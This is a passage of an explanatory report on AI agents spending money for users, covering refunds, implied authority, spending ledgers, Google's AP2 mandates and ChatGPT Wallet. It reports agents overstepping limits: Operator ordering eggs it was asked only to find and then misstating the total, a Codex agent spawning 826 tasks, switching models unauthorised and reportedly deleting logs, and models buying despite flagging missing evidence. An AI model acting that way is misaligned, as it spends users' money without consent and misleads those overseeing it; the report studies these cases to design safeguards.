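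### Refunds owed and refunds given as a favour

A customer can insist on a refund only if the law or a contract requires one. Regulation E and the European consent rules are law, and a bank's terms can't take away the rights they give consumers. A card network's promise of zero liability begins as a private rule, but Benton notes that if the customer's account agreement includes it, the bank can't hold the customer liable for more.

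Other refunds are goodwill. AWS cut the DN42 operator's bill by about 70%, although the servers had run as the agent ordered. A company can refund one customer and refuse the next, or refuse the same customer the next time, so users can't rely on such refunds when deciding how much access to give an agent. People who complain loudly or spend a lot are also more likely to get them, and a small data supplier can afford to refund less than Amazon can.

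Asking the seller first is still sensible, because it is quick and spares the seller a chargeback. But the time limits keep running during negotiations. An American consumer who spends ten weeks exchanging emails with the data service about a credit card charge may miss the 60-day limit for disputing it as a billing error.

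## What a request gives an agent permission to buy

Permission determines which purchases an agent may make without checking with the user again, given what the user asked for. It is a standard for the agent's conduct, so a refund settles who pays for a purchase but not whether the agent should have made it. Courts ask a similar question about implied authority after the purchase, when a seller seeks payment, but the agent has to decide before it buys, often based on a one-sentence request.

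*You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reports that a new Wallet feature will let ChatGPT's agents make purchases for users. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) warns that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge."

### Purchases that nobody asked for

The best-documented case involved a charge of $31.43. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post was testing Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used its own web browser. He gave it an address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". The NZ Herald reprinted his account of what followed.

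1. Operator needed to log in to grocery delivery services to search them. Fowler logged in, without thinking about the credit cards saved there.
2. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price.
3. It switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from the computer.
4. A few minutes later, Fowler's credit card app reported a purchase.

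The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, service and bag fees came to $12.24, and Operator added a $3 tip and $3 for priority delivery. It declined an offer of Instacart membership. It then told Fowler that the total was $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. The search for cheap eggs also went badly, since four dozen from the first site would have cost $23.96 before delivery.

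OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase. The company said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and it was working on stricter confirmation requirements. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, also records that OpenAI acknowledged the failure. Fowler had permitted a search and perhaps a full shopping basket, so the purchase clearly exceeded the request and broke OpenAI's existing rule.

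*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports a much larger case. In July 2026, someone gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a single prompt to check a user interface. The agent started 826 further tasks, moved on to server infrastructure, login systems and release work, and switched to another model without authorisation. It used an estimated $78,000 of tokens, or about $94 per task. Cross blames a fault in a test version of the model. The account comes from a minor news site and the cost is an estimate, so it deserves less weight than Fowler's itemised bill.

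An agent can overstep by turning a search into a purchase, as Operator did. It can also do a different job from the one it was given, like the agent that signed Christian Posta up for Amazon cloud services. Or it can do the right job on far too large a scale, like the one on DN42. A handful of published stories can't show how often any of these happens.

### Only express approval counts

On the strictest view, an agent may buy something only if the user has named the purchase or said yes when the agent asked. A request to find cheap eggs would never permit an order. Under this rule, the agent doesn't have to guess what the user wants, and a developer can enforce much of it with ordinary code by making the payment tool wait for the user's approval. The rule also fits the survey finding that only about one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

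It is hard to decide what a user's request authorizes. A user who says "Buy the September report" hasn't mentioned the sales tax, the supplier's terms or which card to use. If the agent asks about each of these, the user might as well buy the report themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, warns that asking about trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

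Users who can approve whole categories of action in advance may still leave most decisions until the agent acts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. Some participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, including spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

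When the agent did ask, these participants often said yes, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan still counts those 133 as overreach because they fell outside the user's original request, though they were permissible if express approval is all that matters. An agent that proposes enough extras will get some approved, so a yes is better evidence of permission when the agent had a good reason to ask.

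### A request covers what the task ordinarily takes

On one view, a request permits whatever people ordinarily need to do to fulfil it, without the user having to spell it out, since delegating would otherwise hardly be worth the trouble. For example, an employee whose manager sends them to buy a train ticket can pay the booking fee without calling to ask.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* takes roughly this position. It says agents should fill in details the user left out, while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The 2025 Model Spec adds that a model may pursue goals only in ways "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions".

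An agent's permission to buy depends a good deal on the verb in the request. The firm in the data-service example told its agent to "get" September's report from a supplier that sells reports, which probably permits a $30 purchase. Fowler told Operator to "find" eggs, which doesn't permit a purchase. The firm also asked for one report, so its request doesn't permit the agent to buy a second.

The main objection is that a chain of steps that each look necessary can lead to a purchase the user never imagined. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI paper, gives an invented example in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The DN42 agent spent real money on five oversized servers in much the same way.

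Sellers can also change what an agent needs to buy. If the supplier offered the $30 report only with its $588 subscription, the agent would need the subscription to complete the same request. The firm wouldn't have changed its mind, so it would be strange if the supplier's decision expanded the agent's permission.

A sensible limit is that an agent may buy only what the user would have expected to pay for when they made the request, even if it needs something else to finish the task. This allows the booking fee and rules out the plane ticket. An agent that follows this limit will sometimes have to stop with the task unfinished and explain why. The remaining weakness is that users expect different things.

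### Permission varies from person to person

One shopper is happy for an agent to buy anything returnable, while another wants to see every order. Shimizu and colleagues argue that an agent should learn which purchases each person will let it make without asking, and they ran the most direct test so far of whether it can.

They wrote short cards describing clothing purchases and hotel bookings. Each card gave the shopper's history and request, the product, the price compared with the shopper's own limit, the return policy and whether stock was low. In the starting version, everything favoured the purchase. They then usually changed one thing at a time, such as removing the information on whether a shoe was wide enough or making the sale final, and kept the product and the request the same.

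Fifteen people read the cards and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, confirm first or buy automatically. They produced 1,110 labels for 270 cases. They played the shopper on the card and weren't spending their own money, so the labels show what people say they would want in that position.

These people were cautious. When everything favoured the purchase, they chose automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 labels, confirmation in 33 and rejection in four. They also disagreed with one another a lot, especially about price, and were twice as willing to let the agent book a hotel automatically as to let it buy clothing automatically.

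The sixteen models were less cautious. When a person had not allowed an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway between 39% and 87% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing so least often and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B most often. The prompt partly explains this, because it told the models that the user wanted the purchase completed without interruptions unless truly necessary, and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the task unfinished. When instructed instead to buy only when certain and otherwise ask, the models made almost no purchases on weak evidence.

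Some of the models' purchases are hard to defend even under that prompt. Each model had to state whether the product information settled the shopper's concern. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had itself marked the evidence as missing or conflicting before buying.

The models also responded to numbers much more reliably than to circumstances.

| Change to the purchase | What the models did |
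|---|---|
| Price rises from 12% to 90% of the shopper's limit | Bought 91% to 99% of the time under neutral or permissive instructions |
| Price is 20% over the limit | Almost never bought |
| Item is a poor match for the shopper's taste | Bought 89% of the time |
| Clothing sale is final | Held back 92% of the time under the most cautious instruction, but only 17% under the most permissive |

Giving an agent a maximum price should therefore work better than asking it to be sensible, at least in a test where the price and the limit appear side by side on a card.

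Shimizu and colleagues then tried to predict which automatic purchases each person would allow. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own labels had a median accuracy of 0.79, with individual results ranging from 0.61 to 0.93. A rule built from other people's labels did much worse than one built from the person's own, so the disagreement between people was not just noise.

An accuracy of 0.79 is only slightly better than that of a rule that never buys anything, which would match roughly 75% of the clothing labels because people allowed automatic purchases in about a quarter of those cases. A fuller version of the learned rule reached 0.86 for clothing. Its advantage was much larger for hotels, where it reached 0.81 and a rule that never booked would be right only about half the time.

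The method's rules also failed to carry over from one domain to the other. For the one person who labelled all 270 cases, rules learned from clothing or hotels were right 83% to 91% of the time in the same domain but only about 32% in the other, roughly what random guessing among the three answers would achieve. Someone who wanted an agent to buy clothes, hotel rooms and data reports might have to judge dozens of examples of each, and a small firm that buys a few reports a year will never supply that many. Nobody judged the same case twice, so some of what looks like a person's settled limit may be a passing mood.

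Written rules may be a more practical way to use this information. The researchers turned each person's labels into a short list, with entries such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the model's instructions. Unauthorised purchases fell for all sixteen models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 11% of the purchases it should have left alone, down from 42%, but Qwen3-Next-80B still made 48%. The models also missed 36% of the purchases that the person would have allowed, up from 15%.

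A deeper objection is that even if an agent correctly predicts that its user would say yes to a $15 spreadsheet, the user hasn't said yes. They may want to choose for themselves, or have a reason to save money this month that doesn't appear in their history. What an agent has learned about someone is therefore a better reason to be more careful than usual than to be less careful.

### What developers tell their models

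OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec combines the strict view with the ordinary-needs view. It requires the model and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause (including spending money), and the points at which it must stop and ask. The product's design can set the scope, or the model can agree on it with the user at the start. The model acts freely within the scope but must ask before going beyond it, even when the extra step "seems to be in the user's best interest".

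In one example of how this should work, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the model to book everything through a saved travel account. The model replies with a short plan that includes flights, three nights in a hotel, a total of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to start. The user had approved the bookings in general terms but had not given a budget, so the model proposes one and asks for approval once instead of before each booking.

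The document also lists "direct expenditures" among the side effects that a model should keep to a minimum, and notes that even generating text "may technically consume the user's time and money". It forbids a model to acquire resources or start other agents unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. The 826 Codex tasks would clearly violate those rules. But OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the document, and Operator's egg order shows that a stated rule can fail even in an easy case.

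OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, published on October 29, 2026 and organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part on how models should use conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. This addition moves OpenAI somewhat closer to learning each person's preferences.

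The new text also limits what a model may do with such a prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells the model not to treat its guess about what someone might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The same distinction should apply to purchases. If a shopper asks for a pair of shoes, the model can use the shopper's history to choose between two pairs, but not to conclude that the shopper has ordered another.

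OpenAI made another change that could matter more for spending. Users can now explicitly override the section on controlling side effects, which nobody could override in the 2025 version. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference, since users could already approve particular side effects by widening the scope. The default still applies to someone who only writes "get the report", because that request doesn't explicitly override it.

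Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to stay within what it is authorised to do. This lets a good agent handle cases that no rule covers, but it gives users less to check the agent against than a recorded maximum cost does.

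Developers who build on these models can add instructions about spending, and probably should, because ordinary purchases raise many difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in OpenAI's new document have obvious answers and so give little help with such cases.

### Five hard cases

A rough calculation helps to sort them. Suppose p is the chance that the user would object to a purchase, L is what they would lose if they did, and c is what it costs them to answer a question. Asking is worthwhile when

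pL > c.

If a question takes a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour, c is 50 cents. The calculation helps an agent decide which doubts about a request are worth raising, but it doesn't create permission, because a user is entitled to refuse a purchase that would save them money. L has to include later charges, and the agent's estimate of p may be poor, as the purchases made despite missing evidence suggest.

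| Purchase | Only express approval | What the task ordinarily takes | The person's own line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 fee to download the $30 report | Ask | Pay | Pay, for most people |
| $15 spreadsheet version | Ask | Leave out | Buy only for someone who usually wants one |
| Free trial that needs a card | Ask | Unclear | Ask, unless the person has welcomed similar trials |
| Licence needed to install a package | Ask | Accept if the terms are standard | Follow the firm's policy |
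| More use of a service already paid for | Depends on what the user approved | Continue within reason | Compare with past use |

**A small necessary fee.** The firm expects to pay $30, and the checkout page adds a $2 download fee. If there is a 5% chance that the firm would object, asking saves it ten cents on average and costs 50 cents. The agent should pay and mention the fee afterwards. But several fees can add up to a large increase. Anyone ordering Fowler's eggs from Instacart would have had to pay the delivery, service and bag fees, which together almost doubled the price. An agent with permission to order should compare the final total with the price the user had in mind. If the gap is large, it should ask before paying.

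**An optional add-on.** The request doesn't cover the $15 spreadsheet, because the agent can get the report without it. The agent can offer the spreadsheet in its final message instead. This holds even for a firm that has bought spreadsheets before, unless it has said it always wants them. The $3 tip on the eggs is harder to judge, because the form makes it optional but many people regard it as part of the price of delivery. A preference the user has stated once, such as "tip 15%", would be a better guide than the agent's idea of what is customary.

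**A free trial that needs a card.** The strict view is clearly right here. The trial leads to $588 in later charges, though it looks like a smaller step than paying the $2 fee because nothing is due today. Even with only a 10% chance that the firm would object, the expected loss is $58.80, more than a hundred times the cost of asking. September's report will still be available in an hour, so the agent has time to ask. If the firm had told the agent to use a free trial wherever possible, the agent could start an ordinary one and report the cancellation date. It should still ask before accepting a 12-month minimum, since few people who say "free trial" have that in mind.

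**A licence needed to install a package.** A developer who asks a coding agent to get a program running has probably permitted it to install common open-source packages and accept their licences. A project may use hundreds of packages, so stopping for each one would be impractical. But some software is free for individuals and requires payment from larger companies, and other licences restrict commercial use or impose conditions on anyone who distributes the finished product. The agent often can't tell how many people the company employs or whether it plans to sell the program. It should accept licences that the project already uses or that the company has approved, and stop when a licence requires payment or depends on facts about the business that the agent doesn't know.

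**More use of a service already paid for** involves no new seller or contract. The user knowingly opened the account and approved a price per unit, but usually not a quantity. An agent could treat this as express approval for more use, but the same reasoning would cover the 826 Codex tasks and the five DN42 servers. Each additional unit costs too little to seem worth asking about, so the agent needs to judge the cost of the whole job. It can estimate that cost before it starts, using earlier jobs as a guide, and keep a running total that includes any helper agents. If it expected a job to cost $5 and has spent $10, it should tell the user before spending more, because the user agreed to the work on the basis of a cost that has turned out to be wrong.

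## Spending limits and signed mandates

A spending limit is a rule in ordinary software that blocks spending beyond a set amount. An agent can also keep a running total and warn the user when a job costs too much, but the limit still works if the agent miscounts or doesn't give the warning. Sellers and banks can't see the software that enforces the limit, so some payment schemes also use a mandate, a signed, machine-readable record of what an agent may buy and on what conditions.

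### Why the limit belongs outside the model

The firm could write "never spend more than $400" in the agent's instructions. This would often work, since models usually keep to a price limit that appears next to the price. But in a long task the agent has to add up its own purchases, and a model can miss a wrong total even when told to check. Text on a web page can also lead a model to treat the limit as not applying, and a helper agent may never have received the instruction.

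*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "sovereignty boundary" between the model and payments. The model can compare invoices and suggest a payment, but ordinary software decides whether to make it. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells a system built this way, though the principle doesn't depend on their product. The paper illustrates the design with an invented company rather than test results.

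The limit has to apply before the payment, because a completed charge is hard to reverse and cloud billing data can arrive a day late. It also has to cover every way the agent can pay. The agent charged Fowler's eggs to a card he had saved with Instacart, so a limit on a separate card for the agent would not have stopped that order.

### Reserving the money first

Software can enforce a spending limit with a ledger that all the firm's agents share. Let B be the limit, S the amount already spent, and R the amount reserved for payments still in progress. Each purchase takes four steps.

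1. The software works out W, the most that the action could cost, including tax and fees. For a metered service, it must also cap the quantity. A server at $2 an hour has a worst case of $48 if a timer shuts it down after 24 hours, and no worst case without a timer.
2. The ledger checks that S + R + W ≤ B and, if so, adds W to R. It must do both in one indivisible operation, so that no other request can come in between. If the sum is too large, it refuses.
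3. The software makes the payment, with an idempotency key if the seller accepts one.
4. Once the outcome is certain, the ledger subtracts W from R. If the payment went through, it adds the actual cost to S.

Suppose the limit is $400 and the agent is buying the $30 report, with up to $5 in fees. The ledger reserves $35, which leaves $365 for everything else. The final price is $32, so the ledger records $32 as spent and returns the other $3.

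Under this procedure, S + R can never exceed B, because step 2 only admits a reservation that fits, and step 4 replaces the reservation with a cost no larger than W, or with nothing. Total spending therefore stays within the limit as long as W is the true maximum, every payment goes through the ledger, and the ledger releases money only when a payment can no longer happen.

Agents can exceed the limit if checking the budget and reserving the money are separate operations. If two of the firm's agents share a budget with $400 left and each tries to spend $300, both can pass the check before either reserves the money.

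1. The first agent's software reads the ledger and finds $400.
2. The second agent's software reads it and also finds $400.
3. The first agent pays $300.
4. The second agent pays $300.

The firm has spent $600, although each check was correct when the software made it. With an indivisible reservation, the first request leaves $100 and the ledger rejects the second. Blackburn and colleagues give a similar example, in which two $4,000 requests arrive together when an agent has $5,000 left for the month. Their ledger handles the requests one at a time, so only one succeeds.

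An agent that delegates can cause the same problem without unlucky timing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The first agent could instead divide the allowance. If it split $400 among four helpers, each would get $100, but none could buy something for $120 even if the others had spent nothing. A shared ledger avoids both problems.

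### When a payment times out

The third condition, about when to release money, is easy to break after a timeout. Suppose the agent reserves $300 of its $400 and sends a payment, but gets no reply. After ten minutes the ledger marks the payment as failed and releases the $300. The agent then spends $250 with a different supplier. An hour later the first payment goes through, and the firm has spent $550.

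An idempotency key would not have prevented this, because the second order was a different purchase with its own key. The ledger should have kept the $300 reserved. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the request, its unknown outcome and the permission behind it, and treating the item as possibly already bought. Blackburn and colleagues likewise call a timeout "an unknown state, not an instruction to retry blindly". Their design also lets reservations expire, which is safe if the software never sent the payment but could produce the same $550 bill if it did.

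Keeping the reservation also limits the damage when a key fails. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout, an agent may change the order, split it or switch to another tool, and the seller then can't match the new attempt to the old one. The firm may still buy the same thing twice, but it can't spend more than $400 in total.

The drawback is that a seller who never replies could tie up $300 indefinitely. A payment credential that works once and expires quickly would help. If it expired at 10:05, the software could check with the card issuer afterwards whether anyone had used it, and release the money if nobody had. Without such a credential, a person may have to contact the seller.

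### What different caps miss

A cap on each payment stops one large purchase but not many small ones. The financial company whose agent made 15,000 calls paid about $3.30 for each, so a $5 cap per call would have allowed the whole $50,000. A total cap of $500 would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes "misuse under valid authorization", in which each payment can satisfy the rules while the total is spending that nobody intended. The survey distinguishes rules about which functions an agent may call, rules about single transactions, and rules that take account of what has already happened. Only the last kind can include a cumulative limit.

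A total cap needs a period as well as an amount. If a $500 limit resets on the first of each month, an agent can spend $500 on October 31 and another $500 on November 1. A limit on spending in any 30-day period prevents this.

Even a total cap can miss a subscription like the data service's, because most of the $588 falls due in later months. To catch it, the ledger has to reserve the whole obligation at sign-up:

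W = amount due now + (payment per period × minimum number of periods) + any unavoidable fees

For the data service, that is $0 + ($49 × 12) + $0 = $588. The table compares this method with simpler caps.

| Action | $100 cap per payment | $500 cap on payments per month | $500 cap on total obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $600 purchase | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 1,000 payments of $1 | Allowed | Stopped after 500 | Stopped after 500 |
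| $49 a month with a 12-month minimum | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Accepting an indemnity, with nothing to pay | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A subscription with no minimum term and no end date has no fixed maximum cost. The firm could reserve $147 to cover three months and have a person decide, before that runs out, whether to continue.

Ordinary software can add up prices, but finding the numbers is harder. The 12-month minimum may appear only in a paragraph of the terms, so the ledger would depend on the model to read it correctly. A cruder but more reliable rule is for the firm to refuse any sign-up that stores a card unless a person has approved it.

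Accepting terms needs a separate rule, because an indemnity has no price to set aside under a spending limit. The firm could keep a list of contracts its agents may accept and block the rest. This is straightforward if the agent has a dedicated tool for sign-ups, but in a browser, accepting a contract may look like any other click. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ceLLMate that checks the requests a browser sends and links them to actions such as making a purchase. A similar check could detect when an agent is accepting a contract, if someone had identified which requests on each website do so.

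A purchase can also stay within every limit and still waste the money. Wagman imagines an agent with $5,000 to plan a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The spending stays within the budget, but the budget gives the airline no information about which weekend the family wanted.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes an agent that is authorised to pay a holding deposit on a flat, up to a set limit, and to send only the documents the application requires. After it pays the deposit, the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. If security software blocks that demand, it protects the user's data, but the application fails and the user loses the deposit. The paper argues that current security methods protect the system but leave the user to pay for the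 failure. It acknowledges that a person handling the application might lose the deposit too. An agent could reduce the risk by getting the full list of required documents before it pays anything non-refundable.

### When the limit changes during a task

An agent can also obey a limit that no longer applies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of an agent negotiating a purchase with a limit of $20,000. During the negotiation, its organisation cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it makes a purchase that nobody has authorised.

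A ledger that checks the current limit when it reserves funds would refuse the payment, but by then the agent may have agreed to the deal. If the agent accepts a price of $15,000 on Monday and the payment is due on Friday, the contract probably dates from Monday. The software therefore has to check the limit before the agent accepts the offer and again before it pays. The seller may also have a claim based on apparent authority if the organisation told the seller about the $20,000 limit but not about the cut.

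Reid and colleagues suggest confirming the agent's permission before it closes the deal and allowing a cooling-off period afterwards. Confirming permission is more dependable because the organisation can do it alone. A cooling-off period between two businesses usually exists only if the seller agrees to one.

Checking the limit every time can be slow, so some systems keep a recent copy. Blackburn and colleagues would accept a copy only below a certain age, which falls as the risk of the payment rises:

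current time − time of the copy ≤ the shorter of the risk limit and the policy limit

If policy allows a copy up to an hour old but the risk rule allows only five minutes, the software must fetch a new copy after five minutes. The proposed system would always check the current status for a new payee, a high amount or an irreversible payment.

Lowering a spending limit can't stop a payment already under way. As Zhou and Zhang explain, cancelling the agent's credential blocks a retry, but it doesn't withdraw a request the seller has received or show whether that request succeeded. If the organisation lowers the limit to $10,000 while $12,000 is reserved, the ledger can block all further spending, but someone has to ask the seller to stop the $12,000 payment.

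### How Google's Agent Payments Protocol works

A ledger controls what the firm's own software will pay, but it doesn't show the seller or the bank what the firm allowed. The idea of giving outsiders proof predates most agent payment schemes. *Authenticated Delegation*, a paper from January 2025, argued that agents need a verifiable link to the person who authorised them. As Blackburn and colleagues describe it, the paper proposed adding agent credentials to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards for giving software access to accounts and for logging in.

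Google applied a similar idea to shopping in September 2025, when it announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2 relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. If the document is changed after it is signed, the check fails.

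AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers how much it will pay, to whom and with which card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. According to UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, the first protects the business and the second protects funds.

When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

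1. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs a record of its contents and price.
2. A trusted screen shows the user the cart and the payment. Ordinary code must run this screen, so a language model can't alter what the user sees.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint. The screen signs both mandates with the user's key, or with the key of an approved agent company.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card.
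5. The seller checks the checkout mandate against the cart it signed, and takes the payment. The agent receives a signed receipt for the order and another for the payment.

A user who won't be there to approve the final cart signs "open" mandates in advance, which set conditions such as "buy these shoes when the price drops below $100". The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase with its own key. The seller and the payment companies then use ordinary code to check the closed mandates against the user's conditions. A seller that isn't sure it can meet the request can require the user to return and confirm.

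The conditions can name the permitted sellers, the items and quantities, a price range, and a total budget for repeated payments. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. In one example in the documentation, a mandate to buy gold trainers lasts exactly an hour.

Suppose the firm signs an open mandate for one copy of the September report from this supplier, for at most $35, valid until midnight. A $2 download fee would fit. The $15 spreadsheet would not, because the seller has to reject a cart with an extra item even when the total is within the limit. The trial would fail for the same reason if the supplier listed it as a separate item. But if the supplier sold the report as part of a membership and put the 12-month minimum only in its linked terms, the order could pass, because the item and price checks don't cover those terms.

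AP2 is weaker on repeat orders. An agent may not use an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt showing that the last attempt failed. After a timeout it has no receipt, so it must wait, as a careful agent should. However, AP2 relies on the agent's software to follow this rule, even though the same specification treats the agent as "a potential attacker". A signature proves what the user allowed but doesn't show how often the agent has used the mandate, so somebody still has to keep a record of each use. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues that adds a use-once check to AP2, to stop an agent or an attacker from reusing a mandate.

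AP2 has a condition for intended repeat payments. The firm could let its agent pay the supplier once a month, at most 12 times, with a total budget of $360. The agent would then buy each month's report for $30, and the firm would have no subscription to cancel. But the mandate would have to last a year, and the firm may change its mind long before it expires. The signature would still be valid, so the companies checking it would also need a way to find out whether the firm had withdrawn permission.

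### A record of the purchase, but no remedy

In August 2026, Fortune published the most direct criticism of AP2, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, by Aashis Luitel, a researcher who has studied data breaches. The rest of the headline calls AP2 "no help when it [the agent] buys something you didn't approve".

Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's records show a charge. All three can be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used a login that the user approved weeks earlier and that still worked at the checkout.

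A mandate could prevent that purchase if the shop required one, because the user never signed anything permitting an order. The criticism is stronger once a purchase has gone through. AP2 sets rules for checking the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but does not cover how companies resolve disputes. According to its documentation, though, AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish who is liable.

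The value of a signed mandate as evidence depends on which law applies. Under the European consent rules, a user could use a mandate for "one report, at most €35" to get a refund for the subscription. Under the American debit card rules, the same mandate might only prove that the agent exceeded its authority, which wouldn't help the user. A broad mandate, signed to avoid being interrupted, can also count against the user because it gives the bank good evidence of consent to whatever the agent bought.

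Wagman makes a related objection, that a signature can't prove the agent understood what the user wanted. She proposes settling liability in advance, for example by making the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply pay for it. Card companies did something similar with chip cards by making whichever side had not adopted the technology bear certain fraud losses. Wagman founded the company Integria AI and argues for more ways to verify agents, so she may have a commercial interest in the subject. Her point about incentives is still good, because the companies now writing the standards would each prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

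The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would address part of the problem. It would generally require agents that act for users under limited, revocable permission to keep real-time records, and would direct a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that permission. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's request to the records of the shop and the payment company.

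### ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The company first offered it to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase.

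*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how users approve a purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint. The card network issues a payment token, with its own number, security code and expiry date, only after this approval. OpenAI keeps a record of each approval, and the card's existing protection still applies to disputes, such as one over a defective item.

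For now, ChatGPT Wallet limits spending by requiring the user to approve each purchase. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). The wallet will then need to handle simultaneous purchases and payments that get no response, which matter much less while a person approves every order.

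| Scheme | What the user approves | Limit on spending | How long permission lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | The final cart and payment | The exact total | One purchase |
| AP2, user absent | Conditions for a later purchase | A price range, plus a total budget for repeat payments | Until the mandate expires |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The items, total and card for each purchase | The total on the screen, with broader limits planned | One approval per purchase, with an expiry date on the token |
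| ChainIT | A standing grant, plus any purchase outside it | Per payment and in total | A set period for the grant, and seconds to minutes for each payment |

Mastercard Agent Pay gives agents payment tokens that work within limits the user has delegated. Zhang and colleagues note that the network authorises each payment separately, which they consider a poor fit for agents that make many tiny purchases. A total limit therefore works only if someone adds up the payments. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a seller confirm that an agent is genuine, according to Blackburn and colleagues. This check doesn't replace a spending limit, because a genuine agent can still buy the wrong thing.

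Recurring charges are harder for all of these schemes to control, because the seller starts the later payments. The approval screen for a free trial may show a total of $0. It would protect the user much better if it also showed the $588 minimum and the date of the first charge. A token that worked only once would make the first $49 renewal fail, but the firm would still owe the money if the contract was valid. Withdrawing the agent's permission can prevent the next purchase, but the firm still has to cancel the existing subscription with the data service.

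## Asking the user before committing

A spending limit can still allow purchases the user doesn't want, so an agent may also need a confirmation gate, a point at which it must stop and get the user's approval. ChatGPT Wallet has one for every purchase. With many other agents, the model has to decide when to ask.

### Where the gate belongs

The agent should ask the user at the last step that can still be undone. On the data service's website, it can fill in the form, tick the box and leave without consequences, but clicking "Start free trial" submits everything. If the agent asks before it visits the site, it won't yet have found the 12-month minimum. The firm can still cancel until October 7, but the agent may have stopped running by then, so it should ask before it clicks.

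*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that current agents typically work from start to finish and let users inspect only the final result. This is fine for a draft letter, which the user can throw away.

*When Friction Helps* (2026) offers some evidence that asking for confirmation just before an action becomes irreversible is useful. Participants made moves through a blockchain system, with or without this step. They performed better with it, although only 33% of them ever used it to reject a move, so the pause may have made people more careful in general. But they were confirming their own choices, which they already understood, whereas a user who has been away from the computer knows much less about an agent's choice.

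An approval should cover only the price and terms that the user saw. The agent's software can save both and compare them with the order just before sending it. If the total has risen or the seller has changed the terms, the agent has to ask again. A user who doesn't want to be asked again about a $2 fee can approve "up to $35" instead of exactly $30.

A metered service, such as a rented cloud machine, has no checkout step that fixes the total cost. The agent should ask the user before starting the machine, stating the hourly rate and when the machine will shut down, and ask again if the job needs more than the user approved.

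### What the prompt should show

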